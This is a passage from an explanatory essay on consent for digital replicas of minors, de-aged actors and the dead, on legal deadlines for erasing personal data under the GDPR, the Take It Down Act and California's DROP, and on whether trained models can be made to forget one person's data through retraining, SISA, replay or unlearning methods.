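Animation studios already cope with a similar problem when they recast boys whose voices break, which is one answer to producers who might object that a sixteen-year-old's voice would be worth little if the licence had to end within two years. The bill's exception for union agreements is harder to justify, because it removes the limit for minors as well as the one for adults. A child actor under a union contract that covers replicas would lose both the automatic end at eighteen and the court's review. Even if the union negotiates good terms,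 the child hasn't agreed to them as an adult.

### An actor who looks younger than they are

In the film *Here* (2024), Tom Hanks and Robin Wright knew the script and acted their scenes themselves, while software made them look decades younger. Under the definition in California law and the NO FAKES Act, the result is a digital replica only if the change materially altered the performance's "fundamental character". Making someone look forty years younger might or might not do that, and the definition doesn't mention age.

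The case is clearer when a studio generates a 60-year-old actor as she looked at 25, without her performing at all. The result is a replica, and the studio needs her permission. Whether she can give it depends on her real age. The NO FAKES Act's limits for minors are based on her age during the licence, so they wouldn't apply even if the film showed her at fifteen.

Sexual material is different because, under the US law on abusive images described earlier, a sexually explicit scene made from photographs of the actor at fifteen would be illegal even if she consented at sixty. A system that handles replicas therefore needs at least three ages: the person's age in the source material, their age when they agreed, and their apparent age in the result.

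The description an actor signs should also state how old her replica will look. If she agrees to "a brief appearance as the hero's mother", she may imagine herself as she looks now, while the studio plans a flashback that shows her at 25. Producers could also use the younger replica in roles that would otherwise go to her or to actors who really are 25. She can't consent on behalf of those actors, which is a good reason for unions, as well as individual actors, to negotiate over replicas.

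A younger replica can also mislead people about when something happened. If a politician's replica looks thirty and comments on immigration, viewers may mistake the clip for an old interview and conclude that he has changed his mind. A "made with AI" label may not correct this, since people also use AI to restore old footage. The label should also give the year the clip was made.

### Someone who died without saying

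*Roadrunner* (2021), a documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018, used a synthetic copy of his voice to read aloud an email he had written. The director said he had checked with Bourdain's widow, Ottavia Busia, and his literary executor. Busia, who had separated from Bourdain, publicly denied saying that he would have approved. Nobody could show what Bourdain himself thought about a machine speaking his words.

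Epicurus argued that death can't harm us because once it comes we no longer exist. If so, nothing a company does with a dead man's voice can wrong him. The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied in 1984 that the victim is the person who was once alive. People care about things beyond their own experience, such as their reputation or their children's future, and events after their death can defeat those interests. Pitcher denied that this requires the future to change the past. If the world ended during the next presidency, that would make it true today that the current president is the second-to-last. Similarly, a false endorsement in 2030 could make it true that a woman who died in 2020 was always going to have her name misused.

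This argument is more convincing for someone who had a definite wish. The actor Robin Williams restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years after his death, and a company that ignored the restriction would frustrate his plan. Someone who died in 1985 can't have had a view about voice models, but she may have had interests that bear on them, such as not appearing to support a party she hated. That is a reason against some replicas, but hardly against one that reads her own letters to her grandchildren.

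Most of the laws leave the decision to heirs or whoever else acquires the rights. Relatives often know what the person would have wanted, and a company needs somebody to ask. But heirs may also earn money from the replica, and they may disagree, as Bourdain's family and friends appear to have done. OpenAI at first left heirs to object after the fact. According to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, the company temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions" of him. Scripps News reports that OpenAI restricted such videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. The family of an unknown person may never find out about such a video, let alone be able to raise an outcry.

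The NO FAKES Act would also favour heirs who use the likeness. After the first ten years, they could renew the right only if they showed authorised public use within the previous two years. Under the amended bill, an old film or album still on sale counts as use, so a singer's children could keep control without ever making a replica. A teacher's children usually have nothing on sale, so if they wanted nobody to copy her and authorised no use of her likeness, they would lose the federal right to prevent copying after ten years. California's 70-year protection wouldn't help them much either, since it covers only people whose likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it through their death.

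Another view is that permission ends at death, as an agent's legal authority generally does. There is a good argument for this, since a dead person can't withdraw a consent that turns out to be a mistake. But wills and organ donation depend on some decisions remaining valid after death, and an actor may want a replica to finish her last film. An explicit instruction should therefore remain valid after she dies, while a general licence that doesn't mention death should end. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract, by contrast, consent continued after death by default.

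This view forbids a replica if the person never gave permission. People can easily confuse it with the view that her rights end at death, which would let anyone make one. The GDPR is close to that second view, since it doesn't apply to dead people's data and lets member states decide whether to protect it.

The Danish ministry justified fifty years of protection after death on the grounds that replicas can offend survivors and risk spreading misinformation. Both reasons concern the living, so they hold even if the dead have no interests. Fifty years is a sensible length on those grounds, because most people who knew the person will have died by then.

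If someone dies without leaving instructions, the fairest default is that nobody may make her say new things for profit. Her relatives should be able to refuse a replica for any reason, but they should have some evidence of what she would have wanted before they approve one. Documentaries need more freedom to use replicas. The NO FAKES Act would let them do so without permission unless the replica creates a false impression that the person really took part. The documentary *Roadrunner* might have failed that test, since it didn't label its synthetic lines.

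## How fast must a system act, and under which version of the law?

When someone withdraws a permission, the company that relied on it has to check who they are, find their data and remove it. Laws allow from two days to about three months for this, and the deadlines run from different events. The table compares an erasure request under the GDPR with two newer American systems, the federal Take It Down Act and California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP).

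| | GDPR | Take It Down Act | California's DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Any personal data | Intimate images published without consent | Data that registered brokers hold |
| Clock starts | The controller receives the request | The platform receives a valid request | The broker downloads a list of requests |
| Time allowed | Reply within one month; erase "without undue delay" | 48 hours | 45 days |
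| Possible delay | Identity check; two-month extension | None once the request is valid | Up to 45 days before the download |
| Clock stops | A reply, and erasure where it is due | Removal, including known identical copies | A status report, after which the cycle repeats |
| Who must act | The controller | The platform that hosts the image | The broker, its service providers and its contractors |

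### A month to reply

Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives a controller one month to tell people what it has done about their request. The Data Protection Commission's *How long will it take?* explains that the controller may take two extra months if the requests are complex or numerous, but must tell the person about the delay and the reasons for it within the first month. A controller that refuses a request must also explain why within a month.

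The duty to erase is separate from the duty to reply. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay" and gives no number of days, so a developer that could delete Ana's recordings in an afternoon can't wait four weeks just because its reply isn't due yet. Withdrawing consent has no reply deadline, because Article 12(3) covers only requests under Articles 15 to 22 and withdrawal comes under Article 7. Someone who wants an answer by a deadline can withdraw her consent and request erasure in the same message. Suppose Ana did both on 1 March.

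According to IAPP's *DSARs*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the response period begins the day after the request and ends at midnight on the same date a month later. If that date falls on a weekend or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. Ana's reply is therefore due by the end of Wednesday, 1 April. A full extension would move the deadline to 1 June.

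The developer can't gain time by leaving her message unread until 10 March, because the month runs from receipt. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), which cover requests for access to data, add that people may write to any official contact point. A controller may ignore only requests sent to random or plainly wrong addresses.

Ana writes as Ana Weber about a licence in her former name, Ana Horvat, so the developer may reasonably ask for proof that she is the same person. Suppose it asks on 10 March and she replies on 17 March. Lawyers differ on how such a check affects the deadline. Arthur Cox's *EDPB draft guidelines on data subject access requests (DSARs)* describes a pause, which would move the deadline by seven days to 8 April. The Belgian law firm Claeys & Engels writes that the month starts only once the controller is sure of the person's identity, which would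 move the deadline to 17 April. A pause is fairer, because otherwise a controller could ignore a request for nine days before asking a question and still have a full month to respond.

The developer can also stop using the recordings while it checks. The EDPB suggests restricting data in this way when a controller needs time to decide whether to grant an erasure request.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

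The Take It Down Act has a much shorter deadline because an intimate image can spread widely within hours. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) explains that the law covers real and computer-generated images. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal.

*Reminder*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, says a valid removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to identify the image, and a good-faith statement that it was published without consent. Services that mainly host what their users post must handle these requests. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that broadband and email providers are exempt. It also reports that the FTC's chairman told platforms to number each request so that the requester, the platform and the FTC can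 track it.

This statement makes the right to removal depend on consent at the time of publication. A woman who agreed to publishing an intimate picture and regrets it a year later can't honestly sign the statement, so the Act doesn't give her a general right to withdraw consent. She could sign it if somebody copied the picture to another site without asking her, because that is a new publication.

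Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. With two days to decide and a large penalty for leaving an image up, platforms have a strong incentive to remove doubtful images without much checking. That is reasonable for intimate images, since wrongly removing an image usually does far less harm than wrongly leaving it up. The same incentive would be harder to defend for ordinary photographs, which people might want removed to silence a critic or hide news.

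### California's 45-day cycle

Data brokers trade in information about people who often have no direct relationship with them. Through DROP, Californians can ask all registered brokers at once to delete their data. Freshfields' *DROP is Live* (2026) reports that the site opened to consumers on 1 January 2026, but brokers did not have to process requests until 1 August, seven months later.

The state agency CalPrivacy's guidance, *Processing DROP requests*, requires brokers to download new requests at least once every 45 days and report the result of each within another 45 days. If a broker downloads its list on 1 September and someone files a request on 2 September, the broker may not see it until 15 October and can take until late November to finish processing it. TechInformed puts the maximum wait at 90 days.

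Brokers receive each person's details as a hash, a code computed from the text that changes if the text changes, and compare it with hashes of their own records. One list combines first name, last name, date of birth and ZIP code, so a broker that still has a woman under her old surname will find no match on that list, though it may find her through her email address or phone number.

After deleting a person's data, a broker must keep a "suppression list" with enough information to recognise her in records it collects later. Otherwise, her data could return with the next batch of records the broker buys. A developer that repeatedly scrapes the web has the same problem, since deleting a photograph once doesn't keep it out of the next scrape. CalPrivacy lets brokers keep only the minimum information they need for the list and bars them from using that information for anything else.

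The guidance tells brokers to pass deletions on to their service providers and contractors, but doesn't mention customers who have already bought the data. An AI developer that bought a dataset in July could therefore still have a person's data after the broker deletes it.

Fines can reach $200 per person per day. More than 345,000 requests were waiting in early August, so a broker that ignored all of them could in theory owe $69 million for each day of delay. Safar reports in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* that, according to the agency, only about 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests by its August board meeting. Many of the others may not have been late, because the first 45-day period had not ended.

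### Why controllers miss deadlines

The EDPB's erasure survey, adopted in February 2026, suggests that many organisations have little practice with erasure requests. Most respondents had received none in the previous two years. Seventeen of the 32 authorities found controllers whose procedures were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed.

Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high". The true level may be lower, because only 764 of the 7,943 controllers they contacted answered. Some probably did not answer because they feared an investigation, and organisations with poor procedures had more reason to fear one.

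Some controllers struggled to decide how long they could keep data. One had different retention periods for different activities and applied the longest to everything. If a developer did this and a tax rule required it to keep Ana's invoice for years, it would keep her recordings for years too.

Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many controllers leave the data in a backup until a new backup overwrites it, which may take a month or much longer. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup can be unwise, because backups are meant to restore data intact after an attack or a failure. But the controller needs a record of erasure requests so it can apply them again after restoring the system. Otherwise, Ana's recordings could reappear after a server failure, with no sign that she had withdrawn consent.

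Controllers may anonymise data instead of deleting it, but some only replaced names with codes or masked part of the record. This would work especially badly for a voice recording, because people who know Ana can recognise her voice without a name on the file. Others closed a person's account and treated that as erasure, but kept the data in their internal systems.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The erasure cases in the EDPB's report led to much smaller fines. A Finnish parking company paid €70,000 for several violations, including keeping data too long, and the Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. Fines of that size give a large AI company little reason to erase data quickly.

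### When a company has to keep the data

Article 17(3) allows a controller to refuse erasure as far as it needs the data for one of these reasons:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or member state law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

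Cost and technical difficulty aren't among the listed exceptions. Each exception covers only the purpose that justifies it. If Ana threatens to sue, the developer may keep her licence and recordings as evidence, but it can't train on them.

Even an access request can create a temporary duty to keep data. The EDPB's guidelines require controllers to answer a request based on the data they held when they received it, and to keep briefly stored data from being deleted before they reply. If Ana wants to know what data the developer has about her, she should request access before erasure.

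A much larger conflict arose in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and developers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data.

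The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025, except for accounts linked to a list of websites that the news publishers had identified. OpenAI also had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI could therefore still have a chat that an American deleted in June 2025, but it no longer had to keep a chat deleted by a user in France.

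The order fits the GDPR's exceptions poorly. The exception for legal obligations covers only EU and member state law, and this order came from a New York court. OpenAI would have had a better argument under the exception for legal claims, though defending one lawsuit probably did not require keeping almost everyone's deleted chats. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

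The publishers had good reason to ask for preservation, since nobody can recover a deleted chat, and people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might delete the evidence. But a random sample taken before deletion would probably have been enough, and the case later moved toward sampling. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI eventually handed over 20 million with identifying details removed or masked. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026.

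### The law at the act, the request or the judgment

A developer may collect data under one law, receive a request about it under a second and go to court under a third. *Pankki S*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023, involved more than one law. Staff at a Finnish bank looked up the data of J.M., an employee who was also a customer, in late 2013. The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, and four days later he asked the bank who had looked at his data, when and why.

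The Court held that J.M. could use the GDPR's right of access, even though the events took place more than four years before the regulation began to apply. It treated the right as procedural, and procedural rules generally apply from the day they enter into force. Substantive rules, such as those on whether processing is lawful, usually apply to situations already complete only if the new law clearly requires it. The GDPR therefore governed J.M.'s request, but the earlier law determined whether his colleagues had acted lawfully in 2013.

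The law in force at judgment matters most for orders about future conduct. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court refused to award a woman damages under a law that Congress had passed after the harassment she suffered. But it said a court may apply a new law when deciding whether to issue an order about future conduct. By the same reasoning, a judge could apply a new law to order a developer to stop using a person's voice, without making the developer pay for uses that predate the law.

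Court rulings can apply further back in time than new legislation. When the EU's top court interprets a law, its reading normally applies from the day that law took effect, because the judges are explaining what it always meant. This could matter for the consent that Ana's parent gave in 2015, which has to meet the GDPR's conditions under GDPR.eu's *Recital 171 Repeal of Directive 95/46/EC and transitional provisions*. For example, according to the European Commission's *Does consent given before 25 May 2018 continue to be valid*, written consent that met all the requirements remains valid, but a company that used pre-ticked boxes has to ask again.

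The Commission's second example suggests that a pre-ticked box was good enough until 2018. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, the Court held that such a box did not give valid consent even under the old rules. If Ana's parent "agreed" that way, the consent was probably invalid from the start, not just from 2018.

A new law can apply to old data without being retroactive. If a law passed in 2027 declared the January 2026 training unlawful, it would be retroactive because the training was already finished. If it only prohibited running the resulting model starting in 2028, it would govern a continuing activity, even though the data and the training were older. The Take It Down Act works the second way, since a platform can receive a valid removal request in 2026 for a picture posted in 2019. California's AB 2602 also doesn't affect past performances, but it limits new replicas made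 under old contracts.

Retroactive rules are unfair because nobody can obey a law that doesn't exist yet. Developers can obey a rule about continuing use, but it may cost them as much as a retroactive rule if they have to abandon an expensive model that they trained lawfully. A transition period addresses that cost better than a permanent exemption for old data, which would reward companies for collecting as much as possible before a law takes effect. The GDPR gave controllers two years to bring existing processing into compliance.

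The pending changes to the GDPR raise the same issue. If the final text expressly permits training on the basis of legitimate interests, companies will probably argue that it only confirms what the law already allowed, and so covers earlier training too. Ana could reply that it changed a substantive rule, and that under *Pankki S* such a change wouldn't normally apply to finished acts. Legislators could prevent this dispute by stating which training runs the change covers.

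### Ana's nine days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ana's message arrives | Her consent ends and the month to reply begins |
| 5 March | The developer uses her recordings to make an advertisement | Breach, unless another legal basis applies |
| 10 March | The developer logs her withdrawal | It can no longer plead ignorance |
| 1 April | The month ends | Failing to reply or announce an extension is a separate breach |

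The advertisement is a breach even though the developer's records still showed a valid consent. In *Pankki S*, the Court stated that processing must meet the conditions for lawfulness when it takes place, and by 5 March Ana had withdrawn the consent the developer relied on. Article 12(3) gives the developer a month to reply but does not allow it to continue the processing during that time.

Storage is less clear-cut. Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay, not instantly, so a developer may hold the files for a short time while it finds and deletes them. Nine days could be reasonable if the developer needed that long to search datasets, logs and backups, but the delay is harder to justify if the developer had not read the request.

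An excuse can reduce the penalty without making the use lawful. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU's top court held that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent violation. The GDPR also requires them to consider how long the violation lasted and what the controller did to limit the harm. Suppose the developer had processed Ana's withdrawal at once, but one server missed the update because of an unforeseeable fault and used her voice for another hour. That use would still be a violation, but the delay would be excusable. Leaving a mailbox unread for nine days looks negligent, particularly if the developer told people to send withdrawals there.

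## Can a trained model forget one person?

Suppose that by mid-March 2026 the developer has deleted Ana's photograph and recordings from every folder and backup. The model it trained in January is unchanged. Retraining the model without her data would reliably remove her influence, but may cost as much as the first training run. Researchers have looked for cheaper methods since Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. For large models, the cheaper methods that guarantee removal need preparation before the first training run. Methods that work on an existing model often hide what it learned without removing it.

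### Why deleting the file changes nothing

Training software goes through the data in small batches. For each batch, it measures the model's error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After that, it no longer needs the batch. Each weight in the finished model reflects a huge number of examples.

A developer cannot remove Ana's influence by recording the adjustments her data caused and subtracting them later, because those adjustments also changed the ones that followed. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the training data. Ana's number is 8, so the weight moves to 4. The next person's number is 10, so it moves to 7. Subtracting Ana's 4 leaves 3, but a model trained without her number would have moved from 0 to 5.

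In this toy case, anyone can work out the right answer. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that nobody has an efficient way to work it out for a large neural network, where each update depends on all the earlier ones.

Deleting the files may not even keep Ana's recordings from influencing the April model. They will still influence it if the developer builds it by continuing to train the January weights.

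### What would count as forgetting?

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes the aim of unlearning as a model that at least "behaves like" one retrained on the same data without the forget set, which is the data to be forgotten.

Training twice on the same data rarely gives the same weights, because the software starts from random numbers and shuffles the examples. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure. An unlearning method is exact if the models it produces from A(D) have the same probability distribution as the models A produces from D without F. Someone who received one of these models couldn't tell which way the developer had made it.

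Approximate unlearning allows a gap. A common version limits the gap with two numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, both of these must hold:

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

P(retrained model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model in S) + δ

Suppose 1% of models retrained without Ana's data would complete her phone number correctly by chance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, then at most about 1.2% of unlearned models can do so. If ε and δ are both zero, the method is exact.

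Such bounds are rare for the models people now use. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nearly all the methods with proofs were developed for models that sort things into fixed categories, not for models that generate text or images.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model during training. Some people argue that this makes later removal unnecessary, but Bourtoule and colleagues disagree, because the limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything. A small remaining influence may be acceptable to someone who fears exposure, but it doesn't resolve the objection of someone who no longer allows any use of their data.

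A model that has forgotten Ana perfectly may still get some of her data right. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorisation score to explain this:

score = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

If a model completes Ana's phone number 90% of the time with her data and 1% of the time without it, the score is the difference, 0.89. If an image model recognises the child in her photograph as a child 99% of the time either way, the score is zero, so by this measure the model has nothing to forget. Unusual examples tend to score higher because a model can't infer them from the rest of the data. A voice clone should therefore depend on Ana's recordings far more than a general image model depends on her picture.

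### Retraining all or part of the model

Full retraining means removing Ana's items from the dataset and training again from random weights. A developer can collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but it first has to find each person's data and decide what counts as theirs. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's images should cover family photographs, or pictures where the person is only in the background.

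SISA, the method that Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, limits how much of the model any one item can affect. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The developer divides the data at random into separate shards, so that each item is in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the shard's data one slice at a time and saving the weights before each new slice.
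3. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an item, it goes back to the weights saved before that item's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on at most 5% of the data. Ten random deletions require less than ten times as much retraining on average, because some are likely to fall in the same shard. The chance that a given shard contains none of the ten deleted records is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the developer can expect to retrain about eight shards, or 40% of the data. Slices further reduce the retraining within a shard, by at most a third on average for a single request.

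These figures apply when each deletion request covers one item. If the developer scattered ten of Ana's recordings across the shards at random, her single request to delete them would affect about eight shards. The developer should instead keep each person's data in one shard, which requires knowing whose data it is.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On images of house numbers, it handled 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in a thousand categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast. Top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if any of the model's top five guesses is right, fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had seen too few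 examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the accuracy loss in another test, but SISA can't efficiently delete anything from that first model.

They also suggest putting data from people who are likely to ask for deletion in separate, small shards. This would save computation, but they warn that it could make the model less fair, because people the model serves badly may be more likely to ask for deletion.

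For language models, even the basic design is expensive. A company with 20 shards would have to run 20 models for every answer.

A developer can keep a single model and remove one person's data by replaying the training run from a log. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and saves the weights at intervals. To delete Ana's data, the developer returns to the last weights saved before any of it appeared and repeats the rest of the run. The software replaces each of her examples with a dummy that has no effect, so that everything else happens as before.

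In a test on Pythia, an open research model, X deleted a random 5% of the examples from a further round of training. All 2,775,208,960 weights came out identical to those of a separate reference run without those examples. But the replay took almost as long as the original training (3,136 seconds against 3,183), because one of the deleted examples had appeared near the start.

The table shows how much work random deletions would cause if the developer handled them in one batch. It leaves out SISA's slices and assumes that training uses each example once and that the replay can always start just before the first deleted example.

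| Items deleted | SISA with 20 shards: data to retrain on | Replay: share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

Replay therefore takes little compute only when the data arrived late in training. X also found that removing the examples and closing the gaps, instead of filling them with dummy examples, gave different weights each time. "The model trained without Ana's data" can mean many models, so a developer that claims an exact match has to specify which one it matched.

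Neither SISA nor replay can help with the January model unless the developer trained it that way.

### Pushing the content down

Most research on large language models starts from the finished weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training for the forget set by moving the weights in the direction that makes its text less likely. On its own this soon damages the model, because the weights that produce Ana's sentences also produce everyone else's. Developers therefore often train on other data at the same time, and minimise a combined quantity:

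−(error on the forget set) + λ × (error on the retained data)

A higher λ protects the rest of the model but makes Ana's data harder to suppress. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler variant that penalises the model for assigning high probability to the text it should forget. A developer can also train the model to give random answers or to reply that it doesn't know. Knowledge editing is another method of this kind.

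All of these methods use much less computing than retraining a large model from scratch, but the usual ones train against Ana's recordings, so the developer has to keep the recordings for a while after she has asked for their deletion. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that instead uses the remaining training data and information saved during the original training, so the developer can delete her files at once. According to the paper, the GDPR permits developers to keep data temporarily for unlearning, but people would have better privacy if the data were not kept.

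### How researchers test forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential test of unlearning, uses 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model can know about these authors only from training on that data. The tester trains one model on all the authors, then applies an unlearning method to make it forget some of them. The tester also trains a second model without those authors and compares how much more probability each model assigns to right answers than to wrong ones. None of the methods tested in *TOFU* made the model forget effectively.

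*MUSE* (2024) tested unlearning methods on news and books, using six criteria. Three were whether the model could still repeat the removed text, could still answer questions about facts in it, or showed signs of having been trained on it. The other three were whether the model kept its remaining abilities, whether the method could handle large deletions, and whether it could handle repeated ones.

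Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and only counted how often the model failed to give the old answer. A model that refuses every question does very well on that measure, while one that had never seen Ana's data might do worse, because it could guess from the surname Horvat that her family is Croatian.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that the failures to answer could be superficial. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. The paper reported that compressing an unlearned model this way brought back much of what it had supposedly forgotten, with about 89% retained in one example. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change, just as 0.41 and 0.43 both round to 0.4.

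Researchers have since worked on that weakness. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) change only the layers that matter most for forgetting, and report much better resistance to compression on TOFU and MUSE. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, includes compression to 4 bits per weight among its standard attacks.

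Brief retraining is a harder test of whether a model has forgotten. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used six common methods to make Yi-6B, a model with about six billion weights, forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The most aggressive setting of gradient ascent cut accuracy on those texts from 78.9% to 58.2%, but it also cut accuracy on retained data from 65.5% to 49.5%. One round of training on the forgotten texts then restored accuracy on them to about 77% for some methods, including training on random answers.

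That result needs careful interpretation, because training on a text would teach it even to a model that had never seen it. Xu and colleagues also recovered some of the lost performance by training on unrelated text, which is more telling, though the recovery was slower. Open-MMUnlearning deals with the problem by retraining on some facts about a subject and testing on others.

Xu and colleagues also found that the models' internal patterns often survived when the answers got worse. They sort the outcomes by whether the forgetting is permanent and whether it damages the rest of the model. Ana needs permanent forgetting that leaves the rest of the model intact, and they found only one case that seemed to achieve it.

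### One request after another

A company would have to handle withdrawals for as long as it runs the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, found that plain gradient ascent on an eight-billion-weight Llama model ruined its accuracy on retained data after about 25 requests in a row. Many requests contain the same phrases, such as "My name is", and each request makes the model a little less likely to produce those ordinary words, until it eventually loses words it needs for everything else.

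Earlier removals can also degrade what a model learned from data that nobody has yet asked to remove. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this cascading degradation and reports more damage when requests are handled in sequence than when the same requests are handled independently.

FIT, the method in *FIT to Forget*, skips passages that only repeat earlier requests, uses gentler methods on data that the model depends on more, and changes only the layers most relevant to each request. In tests on five models with up to 14 billion weights, it kept the models useful through as many as 300 requests. Forgotten data was also less likely to return after compression or retraining than with other methods. Compared with two other methods for repeated requests, FIT made modest gains of up to 0.09 for forgetting and 0.08 for usefulness, on scores that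 run from 0 to 1.

Results from shorter sequences are mixed. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU examples in five rounds of 80, and its model stayed close to a retrained model on the forgotten material throughout. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) also used five rounds, with image-and-text models. Accuracy on retained knowledge fell gradually, though more slowly with the paper's method than with others.

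Three hundred requests is a small number for a company with millions of users. A developer could group requests into monthly batches and run only twelve rounds a year, but each round would have to remove far more data. The developer would also have to watch for abuse, since Xu and colleagues warn that someone could send a flood of requests to wreck the model.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

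Bogen and colleagues, who include computer scientists and lawyers, argue that unlearning researchers confuse removal, which targets the data's influence on a model's weights, with suppression, which targets the system's output. A developer can achieve either without the other.

The paper's example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain some people's own photographs that showed him, and the model can draw something very like him. An output filter provides suppression without removal.

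The right goal depends on the complaint. If Ana objects that the developer had no permission to train on her recordings, Bogen and colleagues think that removal might be enough and that suppression might be irrelevant. If she objects to hearing her voice used to sell insurance, she needs suppression, whatever data the voice came from.

Yoon and colleagues accept the distinction and want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removal. In their example, a company trains a model on worked mathematics problems without permission. If the model stops answering those problems but keeps the general skill it gained from them, the company still benefits from the data. The same could happen with Ana's recordings if a model learned from them how to pace an audiobook and now uses that pacing in other voices.

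Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Bogen and colleagues had argued that removal can't target a general concept, because no one can say which data it covers. Triantafillou and colleagues define the target as a model trained without any example of the concept. That makes the goal clearer in theory, but they admit that a developer may be unable to list all the examples. For Ana, untraining would cover the files that the developer held about her, while unlearning would extend to every news story and stranger's photograph in which she appears.

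Yoon's strict standard is also impractical to check, because the developer has to retrain the model to make the comparison and then no longer needs the unlearned one. Researchers get around this by running the comparison on small, artificial datasets, but those results don't prove that a method works on a commercial model. Inspecting the weights wouldn't show whether the data was removed either, since different datasets can lead to the same weights. Ana would need evidence of what the developer did, such as a log of the replay, because testing the finished model wouldn't be enough.

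### Learning about Ana from other people

Exact removal covers only the data the developer removes. If a news site, a friend's blog and an old school page all mention Ana, a model retrained without the developer's own files will still learn about her from those pages. It may also learn about her from the developer's next scrape of the web, unless the developer keeps a suppression list, as data brokers do.

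A model can also infer facts about Ana that no one wrote down. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer has removed a person's data, but a user asks the model about her and includes her address and other details. The model may correctly infer her state of health because it has learned from data about similar people how such details relate to illness. Shumailov and colleagues describe a related effect, "ununlearning", in which a user's prompt supplies the removed knowledge and the model uses it as if it had never been removed.

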